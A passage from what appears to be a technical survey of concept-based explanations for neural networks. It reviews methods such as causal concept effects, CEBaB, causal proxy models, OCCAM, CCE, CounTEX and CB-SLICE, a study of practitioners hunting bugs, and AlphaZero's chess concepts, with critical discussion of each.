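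A network satisfies a specification over a set of inputs if the specification is true for every input in the set, which can be a collection of test pictures or a continuous region. The check works on the network's activations rather than on pixels, which makes it practical for large networks. Mangal and colleagues demonstrated it on a classifier for ten kinds of object.

A violation may come from an error in how CLIP or the fitted map measured the concept, rather than a fault in the network. Passing the truck rule doesn't show that the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons, although Mangal and colleagues describe the rule as ensuring this. Trucks have wheels and no ears, so a network that recognised trucks by the road beneath them could also pass, as long as its activations encoded the wheels.

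Later work builds on the same idea. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses comparisons of concept strength to debug networks, and *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) proposes attacking concept-based properties to remove a network's reliance on shortcuts.

### Concepts that are readable but unused

A network can pass the checks on readability and on the rule without using the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b. A probe for "red head" computes 3a + 4b, and the network's woodpecker score is 4a − 3b. Painting a bird's head red in the picture moves the activations from (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.2). The probe's value correctly rises from −1 to 4, but the woodpecker score stays at 7 because the change in a adds 2.4 and the change in b subtracts 2.4.

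Now suppose changing the bill to a chisel shape moves the activations by (0.8, −0.6). This adds 5 to the woodpecker score and nothing to the probe's value. If every bird in the data has either both features or neither, the surrogate "red head + 8" reproduces the network's score exactly.

| Bird | Activations | Probe for "red head" | Surrogate's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | (1, −1) | −1 | 7 | 7 |
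| Red head and chisel bill | (2.4, −0.8) | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Red head only | (1.6, −0.2) | 4 | 12 | 7 |

The surrogate has perfect fidelity on the first two kinds of bird, and its rule uses the red head as the engineer specified, but the network uses only the bill. The original data doesn't show this, so the engineer has to change the head without changing the bill to find out.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) makes the same point about probes in general, and adds that some kind of intervention is probably needed to show that information affects the output.

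### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a measurement. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

E is the average over inputs, and "do" means setting the concept while leaving everything else unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare pictures that contain the concept with pictures that don't, and these may differ in many other ways. The definition assumes that one concept can be changed alone, which is false if, for example, two concepts can't both be present.

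Goyal and colleagues illustrated the difference with a network trained to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. If there are equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, a network that classifies every picture correctly will label 90% of red bars and 10% of green bars as horizontal, a difference of 0.8. But when they switched the colour of each bar, the network's classifications didn't change, so the causal effect of colour was zero. The concept-vector score of Kim and colleagues was 1.0, its highest possible value, which wrongly suggested that the network relied on colour.

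Switching colours is easy when a program draws the pictures. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model that produces a picture from a class, a concept value and some random numbers. They generated pairs of pictures by changing only the concept value, and averaged the difference in the network's output. They tested this on four kinds of picture: the bars, coloured handwritten digits, photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted into some of them, and celebrity faces labelled male or female, with blonde hair as the concept. They could calculate the true effect for all but the faces, where they approximated it with a second generative model known to produce realistic changes of hair colour. The table leaves out the digits, whose colour had 13 possible values instead of two.

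| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Reference effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Difference without intervention | Score of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
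| Blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The generated pairs came close to the reference every time, including on the digits. The last column gives a share of examples rather than the size of an effect, so its scale is different, but a score of 0.76 for a concept with no effect is still misleading.

A second version of the method starts from a real picture and generates a counterpart with the opposite concept value. An engineer can apply it to chosen pictures, such as those the network gets wrong. It was less reliable and estimated about half the true effect for the strongly biased bars and rooms (0.30 instead of 0.58, and 0.35 instead of 0.69).

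Both versions depend on the generative model, which can learn the same correlations as the classifier. If most bicycles in its training data are near cars, it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two tests: changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless concept, assigned to pictures at random, should have none. Failing either test is a clear warning, but a generative model can pass both and still give wrong estimates for the concept of interest.

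### CEBaB's edited restaurant reviews

With text, people can make the changes themselves. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews towards a specific goal, such as making the service bad, while leaving everything else alone. To make the service good, a worker might change "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The four concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or not mentioned. Five other workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, and in 99% of the edits a majority of the workers agreed that the concept had the intended value.

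The ratings let us compare how the network uses each concept with how people use it. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the star ratings. The table shows the average change in rating when a concept goes from negative to positive.

| Concept | Change in people's ratings | Change in the network's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
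| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The order is the same in both sets of effects, and Abraham and colleagues consider them well aligned. Service seems to affect the network's ratings about 45% more than people's, since going directly from bad to good service raised them by 1.42 and 0.98 respectively. However, people's ratings rose by 0.91 when bad service became unmentioned and by 0.53 when unmentioned service became good, for a total of 1.44, which is very close to the network's 1.42. People's averages probably don't add up because each covers different reviews, so the 45% difference is weak evidence that the network overuses service.

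The main purpose of CEBaB is to test explanations. An explanation method sees the original review and has to predict how the network's output would change. The error is the average distance between the predicted change and

f(edited review) − f(original review).

Abraham and colleagues compared six methods with a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the desired concept values and uses the network's output for that review. No method clearly beat the baseline, and only two matched it on any of the three distance measures.

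One of those two, S-Learner, has the form of a concept-based surrogate. A separate model predicts the four concept values from the text, and logistic regression predicts the network's output from them. To estimate the effect of better service, S-Learner edits the service value and recomputes the output. The surrogate receives only the concept values, so it predicts the same change for any two reviews with the same values, even if their wording differs. The comparison was uneven because S-Learner and the baseline used information about the concepts in each review that several other methods didn't have. It still shows that fitting a surrogate to a network's outputs doesn't ensure that concept edits predict the network's response.

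### Surrogates trained on concept changes

Wu and colleagues made the response to concept changes part of the training. Their causal proxy model P is a surrogate that learns from two kinds of example. On ordinary reviews, it has to match the target network's output. It also gets original reviews with an added marker such as "service becomes negative", and then has to match the target network's output for the edited review, which it never sees. Training minimises a weighted sum of

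loss(P(original), f(original)) and loss(P(original + marker), f(edited)).

A second version reserves a group of activations inside the proxy for each concept instead of using a marker. To represent negative service, it copies the service activations that the proxy computes for another review with bad service into the calculation for the original review. The proxy can match the target network only if those activations hold the relevant information about service.

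In tests on BERT, both versions had an error of 0.45 when Wu and colleagues trained them on human edits. S-Learner's error was 0.73 with the same edits added to its training data and 0.74 without them. The extra reviews alone therefore hardly helped, so most of the improvement came from training on BERT's responses to the edits. Human edits are expensive, so Wu and colleagues also tried pairing each review with an existing one whose labels differed for only one concept. The error of the version with markers then rose to 0.63, still lower than S-Learner's.

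Another approach needs no surrogate. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to rewrite the review, then ran the target network on the new text. When the prompt included human edits as examples, this was generally only slightly less accurate than the best proxy. Current language models write much better than GPT-3, so rewriting would probably work better now.

The drawback of a causal proxy model is that people can't interpret it directly, because it starts as a copy of the target network and is about as complex. It can predict how the output would change if the service were worse, but it provides no short rule linking concepts to star ratings. The version with reserved activations is partly interpretable, because Wu and colleagues could trace which words affected the output through each concept. For one review, "loud" counted most strongly against the restaurant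 through the noise concept, while "friendly" and "waiter" counted in its favour through service. "Delicious" also counted in its favour through service, although it belongs to food, so the concepts were imperfectly separated.

The proxies also predicted ratings about as accurately as the original networks and explained their own behaviour better than that of the original networks. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest using a proxy in place of the original. As with a bottleneck model, this would replace the original network without checking whether it uses concepts as intended.

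### Removing concepts with queries only

Many companies let customers send inputs to a network without giving them access to its activations. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, measure concept effects under this restriction, in four steps:

1. A multimodal language model lists the concepts in a picture, without a fixed vocabulary.
2. A segmentation model finds the region of the picture that each concept occupies. OCCAM discards any concept for which this fails.
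3. An inpainting model removes one region at a time and fills the gap with plausible background.
4. The target network classifies the edited picture. The drop in its score for the original answer is the concept's effect.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which locates concepts using the network's activations. For each network, they took 15,380 pictures and removed the regions that each method found, using the same procedure for both methods.

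| Network | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop, CE-FAM | Largest drop, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

The "largest drop" columns show the effect of the most important concept in each picture, averaged over pictures. OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6% of pictures, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

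However, a large drop can have a trivial cause. For a network that recognised macaws, the concepts with the largest effects included "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage", while "beak" and "eye" had very small effects. Removing the macaw removes the whole bird, so the network should be expected to stop recognising it. The small effects of the beak and eye are more informative because they suggest that the network can do without either. Russo and colleagues excluded only regions covering at least 99% of the picture, so a method can get a higher average partly by removing large objects. Removing random regions of the same size would give a fairer baseline.

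Deletion can also produce unnatural inputs. Russo and colleagues found very small differences between the overall statistics of the original and edited pictures, and concluded that inpainting errors don't cause the drops. But they compared whole collections, so particular pictures could still contain traces that affect the network.

OCCAM is most useful for this kind of check when it finds a concept that shouldn't matter. In one example, several vision-language models had to recognise volleyball. Hair was among the three most influential concepts for all of them, and smiling faces mattered for two. An engineer could add such a concept to the surrogate's vocabulary and test whether removing it causes the same drop in the surrogate as in the network.

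### Spurious concepts nobody suspected

The tests described so far work best when the user already has a concept in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can also reveal a spurious concept that the user doesn't suspect.

They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand x-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds, and added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of the training images. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10%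 of the time for every signal and class.

For concept-based explanations, they used the scores of Kim and colleagues. When they tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the network relied on it. Testing directly for the blur did not detect it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, as someone unaware of the tag would, the scores of the spurious and normal networks didn't differ significantly. Heatmaps often highlighted the tag even in networks that didn't use it. The concept scores were less prone to such false alarms.

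Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious signal.

| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
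|---|---|---|
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the classifier. Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. The warning also made people more sceptical in general, as those who saw concept scores for a normal classifier rated it 3 with the warning and 4 without it.

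Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), several of whom had also worked on CME, replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argued that explanations may contain information about spurious signals even if people don't notice it. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of network a single explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from networks it hadn't seen. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on dSprites and on the generated scenes of Shapes3d; guessing would give 50%.

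| Dataset and signal | CME | Heatmaps | Influential training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square in the corner | 71.5% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| dSprites, stripe | 70.7% | 83.1% | 88.1% |
| dSprites, noise | 74.4% | 71.7% | 79.5% |
| Shapes3d, square in the corner | 59.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Shapes3d, stripe | 72.0% | 99.6% | 86.7% |
| Shapes3d, noise | 56.9% | 98.7% | 70.3% |

CME's concept values always gave some indication of the problem, but they were the least informative explanation in five of the six cases. They helped mainly when the picture contained the signal, and on pictures without it, the classifier was right only 53–65% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a few concept values contain much less information than a heatmap.

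The reply shows that the information exists, but it doesn't contradict the finding that people miss it. The classifier learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they relied on the signal. An engineer with one network and an unsuspected fault has no such training data. Cardozo and colleagues themselves say that the information is often imperceptible to people and call for new methods to extract it.

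A surrogate can likewise miss a spurious concept that is not in its vocabulary. If the hospital tag appears on every x-ray of a young child and on no others, a surrogate that uses only bone shape can match the predictions of a network that uses only the tag. An open list of concepts like OCCAM's may include the tag, because the tag occupies a definite region that a segmentation model can find. A blurred background or unusual lighting is harder to capture, since there is no object to remove. The bone-shape surrogate and the network will disagree on x-rays where the tag and the bones indicate different ages. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag is more likely to find such images in data from another hospital than in the original collection.

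## Finding the concepts behind errors

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker "downy woodpecker", and the surrogate gives the same wrong answer. There are three possible explanations within the surrogate:

- It misread a concept. For example, the bird's head is in shadow, and the value for "red head" is "no".
- The rule from concepts to species is wrong. All the concept values are correct, but q gives the black-and-white wings too much weight.
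- The vocabulary lacks a concept that matters. All the values are correct, but they are the same for both species.

To find out which applies, the engineer replaces the concept values with the correct ones and reruns q unchanged. If the surrogate now predicts "red-headed woodpecker", a misread concept caused the error, and replacing the values one at a time can show which. If the prediction is still wrong, the engineer can use other photographs to train a flexible model that predicts the correct species from correct concept values. If this model classifies the woodpecker correctly, the concepts were sufficient and the rule is at fault. If it also fails, the vocabulary is probably missing a concept.

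This test diagnoses the surrogate, but the network may have a different fault. A probe can give the wrong value for a head that the network represents correctly, so the engineer should also brighten the head in the photograph and see whether the network's output changes. In addition, q was trained on the probes' imperfect values, so it may predict poorly from a fully correct set.

### True concept values on CUB

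Kazhdan and colleagues substituted correct concept values on CUB, but they refitted q each time. They first trained a logistic regression model to predict the species from the true values of all 112 concepts, which gave 96.4% accuracy on test photographs. They then ranked the concepts by the size of their weights and found that the top 32 alone gave over 96%.

Next, they replaced CME's values for these 32 concepts with the true ones, starting with the most important concept. They did this for both the training and test photographs, refitting q and measuring its accuracy as they went. With all 32 replaced, q's accuracy exceeded 96%, compared with 82.7% for the original network. The bottleneck model's accuracy also rose substantially when they replaced its concept values. Kazhdan and colleagues inferred that neither model could have learned the necessary concept information from the dataset.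 They therefore attributed the network's errors to the data, which might represent key concepts poorly, and not to its architecture or training.

The experiment does little to support this conclusion. Once all 32 values have been replaced with the true ones, q receives no information from the network or the bottleneck model, so the result would be the same for any model. Refitting q also discards the rule that imitated the network. The 96% therefore measures only how well the concept labels identify the species.

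The labels identify the species well because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. Eight yes-or-no values could in principle distinguish 256 species, and q has 32 values for only 200. Since q gets the same input for every photograph of a species, it gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, so an accuracy of 96% means that it has learned to identify about 192 species.

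By contrast, the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the noisier labels for individual photographs reached only 37.5%. They also found that in about 65% of the cases where the two sets of labels disagree, the crowdworker saw a concept that the cleaned label marks as absent, as can happen when a female looks unlike the male. Substituting the "true" value can therefore replace a correct reading with a wrong one.

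Koh and colleagues were more careful when they tested concept edits on CUB, replacing a concept's value only if the relevant part of the bird was visible. They still called their results optimistic, partly because birds of the same species don't always look alike.

Kazhdan and colleagues may still be right that the models couldn't learn the concept values from the photographs, since no model can detect legs that are out of the frame. But that is a problem with the concept labels, and it doesn't show that the training photographs represent the species badly. Retraining the network on a better collection of photographs would have tested their explanation directly.

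The cleaned labels also make it harder to trace an error to a part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept value from one small patch of the photograph, which shows where the value came from. When they trained it on the cleaned labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, compared with 59% and 46% when they used labels for individual photographs. The model trained on cleaned labels often used the head, which is distinctive for each species, to predict the colour of the body or wings. Its errors about a wing may therefore come from something blocking the head, such as a branch.

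### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

Most networks have no correct concept values to substitute. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, work in the opposite direction. They start from the correct answer and search for a small change in concepts that would lead the network to it. Their method, CCE, has four steps:

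1. Build a bank of concept vectors by fitting a linear probe for each concept, usually with 100 images that show it and 100 that don't. Abid and colleagues started with 170 everyday concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. They dropped any whose probe was less than 70% accurate, which left 168.
2. Scale each vector so that adding one unit of it means adding the largest amount of the concept seen in the data.
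3. Take a misclassified image and search for the amount w of each concept to add or remove so that the network gives the correct answer.
4. Use these amounts as the concepts' scores. A positive score means that adding the concept would help, and a negative score means that removing it would.

For the search, let z be the image's activations just before the final layer, g the rest of the network, y the correct class, and c₁, …, c_K the scaled concept vectors. CCE minimises

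loss(g(z + w₁c₁ + … + w_K c_K), y) + α(|w₁| + … + |w_K|) + β√(w₁² + … + w_K²).

The loss falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. The other two terms keep the change small and limit it to a few concepts. CCE also restricts each w to realistic values, so it can't add a concept that the probe already detects, remove one that is absent, or go beyond the range seen in the data. The search takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on an ordinary processor.

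CCE passes the changed activations through the network's own final layer, so it doesn't need to fit a q. Its scores therefore describe how the network actually responds to the change, though the change may add more than stripes if the vector for stripes also contains other information.

The user still has to look at the image to interpret a score. If a zebra with faint stripes gets a high score for "stripes", the network has probably not recognized them properly. If a dog on a lawn gets a high score for "snow", the network has probably recognized what is in the picture but learned a bad rule, that dogs come with snow.

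### Planted correlations and medical images

Abid and colleagues tested CCE on networks with known faults. They trained 20 networks to recognise cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants from 750 images each. In each training set, one animal appeared only together with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow. They applied CCE to 50 misclassified images of that animal without the concept, and checked whether the concept had one of the three highest scores. The table shows averages over the 20 networks.

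| Method | Planted concept in top three | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.9 |
| Adding one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| CoCoX (an earlier method) | 73% | 4.6 |
| CCE on a network with no planted correlation | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.7 |

The low figure for networks with no planted correlation shows that CCE doesn't simply suggest snow for every dog image that lacks it. Adding concepts one at a time did almost as well as the full search. The restrictions on w mattered more when Abid and colleagues planted two concepts for the same animal, with half the dogs near water and half on beds. For a misclassified dog already on a bed, the simpler method still suggested adding a bed, while CCE gave "bed" a lower score.

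In the main test, the concept bank always included the planted concept. When Abid and colleagues left it out, CCE returned similar concepts or ones that often occur with it. The user therefore doesn't have to suspect snow in particular, but the bank needs to contain snow or a related concept.

They also applied CCE to a network that classified photographs of skin into 114 conditions, after adding eight concepts to the bank, including "dark skin type", "skin hair" and "zoom". For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate tones and 24 of dark skin. The network misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin. In 23 of them, "dark skin type" had one of the three largest negative scores, so reducing that concept in the network's activations would have raised the score for the correct condition.

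This fits the shortage of images of dark skin in the training data. A dermatologist also found CCE's explanations for this network plausible. But the network was only 20% accurate overall, so it made many errors on lighter skin too. Comparing its error rates across skin tones for the same condition would show how much of the problem is specific to dark skin.

The cause of the errors was clearer in a second medical test. Abid and colleagues took a network trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest x-rays taken from the front or back, and ran it on x-rays from another hospital, some of which were taken from the side. They picked 150 side views that the network had misclassified. The concept "lateral view" had the largest negative score in all 150.

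### Concepts defined by text

CCE's scores depend on the example images for each concept. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, drew two random sets of 30 positive and 30 negative images per concept from CCE's own collection. The two resulting vectors for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of only 0.73, where 1 means the same direction, and CCE ranked the concepts very differently with each set. Abid and colleagues normally used 100 images of each kind, so their vectors were probably more stable.

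Concepts that often occur together in the example images, such as green and grass, can also get mixed up. In one test, CCE gave "grass" a large negative score for a picture of a green apple with no grass in it.

Kim, Oh and colleagues' own method, CounTEX, defines concepts using text instead. For example, it subtracts CLIP's representation of "a photo of object" from that of "a photo of striped object" to get a direction for "striped". One small neural network translates the target network's activations into CLIP's representation, and another translates back. CounTEX searches for concept changes in CLIP's representation, much as CCE does in the activations. Training the translators requires images but no labels, and users can add a concept with just a phrase.

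To compare the two methods, Kim, Oh and colleagues used each one to find which concept changes would switch an image's predicted class to another class. They counted a concept as correct if attribute lists for animals and birds showed that the new class has it and the old one doesn't. The score below is the chance that a method ranks a concept it should add above one it should remove, so random guessing scores 0.5.

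| Network | Images | CCE | CounTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a linear classifier | Animals | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| CLIP with a linear classifier | Birds | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | Animals | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | Birds | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CounTEX did better each time, but the test is flawed because the attribute lists describe how the animals differ, not what the network uses to tell them apart. If a network recognises polar bears by the snow around them, a method that correctly identifies this could get a lower score.

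One example does test the network itself. A classifier had labelled a hippopotamus "rhinoceros", and CounTEX suggested adding "water" and removing "field". Kim, Oh and colleagues used an image generator to replace the background with water while keeping the animal, and the classifier then labelled the image "hippopotamus". In the training data, most rhinoceroses stood in fields and many hippopotamuses were in water. The researchers suggest adding images of hippopotamuses with more varied backgrounds to it.

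### From single errors to groups

An engineer with thousands of errors needs to know which ones have the same cause. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups a concept bottleneck model's errors by the model's concept values. The method requires labelled concepts. It could also be applied to a surrogate, but it would then explain only the network errors that the surrogate reproduces.

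CB-SLICE starts by looking for error-prone concepts. For every misclassified image, it sets each concept to "no" and then to "yes" and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change. If the model gives a concept the probability ĉ, the concept's score is

(1 − ĉ) × (change when set to "no") + ĉ × (change when set to "yes").

It averages these scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. Scores are higher for concepts that affect the answer and whose value is uncertain. But a concept can score low when the model is confidently wrong about it. If the model gives "red head" a probability of 0.01 when the head is red, the effect of correcting it has a weight of only 0.01.

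CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images by their values for these concepts. The training objective also encourages images in the same group to have the same true concept values and the same predicted ones. One group might therefore consist of images where the true digit is 3 and the model predicts 2. To describe a group, CB-SLICE finds the concepts whose values most affect whether an image belongs to it.

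Finally, CB-SLICE ranks the groups so that the engineer can start with the most informative. A group ranks highly if its images mostly get the same wrong answer and have similar concept values. CB-SLICE scores very small groups lower because they may be coincidences.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known problem groups:

- Waterbirds, with land birds on water and water birds on land;
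- CelebA, with blond men and women wearing heavy makeup;
- MetaShift, with cats outdoors and dogs indoors;
- MNIST-Sum, where the model adds two handwritten digits, with one pair of digits that is rare in training and another that is nearly always red.

They matched each known group to the most similar group that a method had found, took the ten images most typical of the found group, and counted how many belonged to the known group. The table shows the average share for bottleneck models whose two halves are trained one after the other.

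| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE had the best result on three datasets, and on MetaShift it matched GEORGE, which clusters a model's activations within each class. Konforti and colleagues think it did well because it analyzes only errors. It also had the advantage of using concept labels, which included the concepts that define the known groups, such as the background in Waterbirds. They acknowledge that it may work less well when concept labels are noisy or incomplete.

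The groups also help distinguish misread concepts from wrong rules. In one MNIST-Sum group, the model misread a concept, classifying a 3 on the right as a 2 and outputting 5 instead of 6. In another, it classified both digits of the pair (1, 1) correctly but still gave the wrong sum. These errors were on pairs that weren't red, and the training data had too few such pairs because 90% of its (1, 1) pairs were red. More varied images of the digit 3 could help with the first problem, and more non-red pairs of ones with the second.

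Grouping errors can also correct a hasty diagnosis. In Waterbirds, the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background, the obvious explanation for the remaining errors, does not account for them alone. In one group of errors, the model had wrongly identified land birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in the dataset are water birds, as are nearly all of those on lakes. The wrong size and the lake together led the model to misclassify the birds in this group.

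### Practitioners looking for bugs

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied whether people can find such faults. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a classifier for ten bird species, and asked them whether it was ready for use and what needed fixing. The researchers had deliberately put faults in the training data. For example, every Gila woodpecker was pictured with a cactus, and every pine grosbeak was a red male, although the females are yellow.

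The participants could look at heatmaps, a table of which species the classifier confused, and notes on how experts recognise each bird. They could also see the concepts associated with each predicted species. Crowdworkers had supplied these concepts by describing the highlighted parts of the heatmaps.

Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. Participants received one point for a bug with a suitable fix and half a point for a bug alone. The average score was 3.5, and experienced participants scored up to 7. Balayn and colleagues discussed four specific failures with participants after letting them explore, so these figures partly reflect this help. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, so it doesn't show how many bugs participants would have found anyway.

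Among participants who found at most one bug, those with little experience of image classifiers often didn't know where to start. Three very experienced participants also found at most one, because they didn't want to debug by examining the features a model uses. One participant looked at a few images, decided that the classifier relied too much on colour, and then looked only for evidence of that. Others assumed that the features highlighted in correctly classified images were the right ones.

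All but one participant preferred heatmaps to text lists of concepts. Heatmaps helped with rare errors, such as a goldfinch that looked red because of the lighting. The lists gave a quick overview of a whole species and were more useful for frequent problems, though participants found the scores tedious to interpret.

Participants rarely looked for faults behind correct answers unless someone prompted them. The classifier used water to recognise hooded mergansers, and it still classified the test photographs correctly because they had water too. CB-SLICE would also miss this fault, because it examines only misclassified images. Five participants checked the concept lists for the whole dataset against what they knew about birds, and quickly noticed that "water" and "cactus" didn't belong.

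## Extracting knowledge about the task

In the uses described so far, the engineer already knows what a red-headed woodpecker looks like and checks the network against that knowledge. But a network can be better at a task than the person studying it. A birdwatcher who can't tell two species apart might learn how from the surrogate's rule. Kazhdan and colleagues list such knowledge extraction among the purposes of CME.

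Suppose the rule separates the two species by the shape of the bill. To accept this as a fact about birds, the birdwatcher has to accept three claims:

- The surrogate describes the network, so the network does use the bill.
- The network describes the data, so the bill does separate the species in the photographs.
- The data describe the world, so the bill also separates the species in the wild.

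Fidelity is evidence only for the first claim.

### Reading a rule from a tree or a truth table

In a decision tree, each path from the top to a leaf is a list of conditions joined by AND. Paths that end in the same class are alternatives, joined by OR. If a path to "woodpecker" takes the "yes" branch at "chisel bill" and the "no" branch at "webbed feet", it adds "chisel bill AND NOT webbed feet" to the rule for woodpeckers.

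Barbiero and colleagues extract rules from a table of concept combinations instead. In their simplest example, the task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. One network looked at the picture and produced ten concept values, one for each possible digit. A second, small network predicted "odd" or "even" from those values. After rounding, a typical row of the table has a single "yes". For example, the row where only "three" is present has the output "odd". Joining the rows with that output gives

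odd = one OR three OR five OR seven OR nine.

The small network classified 99.8% of test pictures correctly, and the rule matched the network's predictions on 99.6%. The rule has only five terms, and none of the other methods in the comparison found the logically correct rule. But it can only use the concepts in the vocabulary. It lists the odd digits without referring to division by two, so someone who learned "odd" from it couldn't tell whether 12 is odd.

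The rule describes only this small network. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) uses the same kind of layer to explain graph networks, which take items and the links between them as input.

A surrogate can also show which concepts are enough for the task. The engineer removes concepts, refits q, and stops when fidelity starts to fall. The 32 concepts that nearly suffice to identify the species in CUB came from a similar test on true concept values. A sufficient set may not be the only one, though, because if two concepts such as wing colour and back colour nearly always match, either can replace the other.

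### AlphaZero's evaluation in human terms

Chess is a good test because people have named and studied its concepts for centuries. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a search through possible moves with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs probabilities for the next move and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's outcome.

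McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, predicted v from human concepts. They calculated the concept values c₁, …, c_J directly from the board, without probes, and fitted

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w_J c_J + b),

where tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The fit minimised the average distance between v̂ and v over 100,000 positions from human games. McGrath and colleagues repeated it for versions of the network saved at different points in its million training steps, so they could follow how the weights changed.

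They started with only five concepts: how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player has than the opponent. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The fitted weights approached these values after about 128,000 steps, although nobody had given them to AlphaZero.

Next, they used six broader concepts calculated by Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation. They divided each concept's values by their standard deviation to make the weights comparable.

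| Concept | Weight during training |
|---|---|
| Material (the pieces each side has) | Grows from about 16,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Grow from about 32,000 steps |
| Space | Appears late and stays fairly low |
| Imbalance (how the pieces combine) | Slightly negative, with almost no effect |

The weights are consistent with two other kinds of evidence. From around 32,000 steps, probes could also accurately detect many of these concepts in the network's activations. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, while the one at 32,000 evaluated it well. He saw king safety as the main improvement by 64,000 steps. One expert's impressions aren't a precise test, but these were based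 on how AlphaZero played rather than on the regression.

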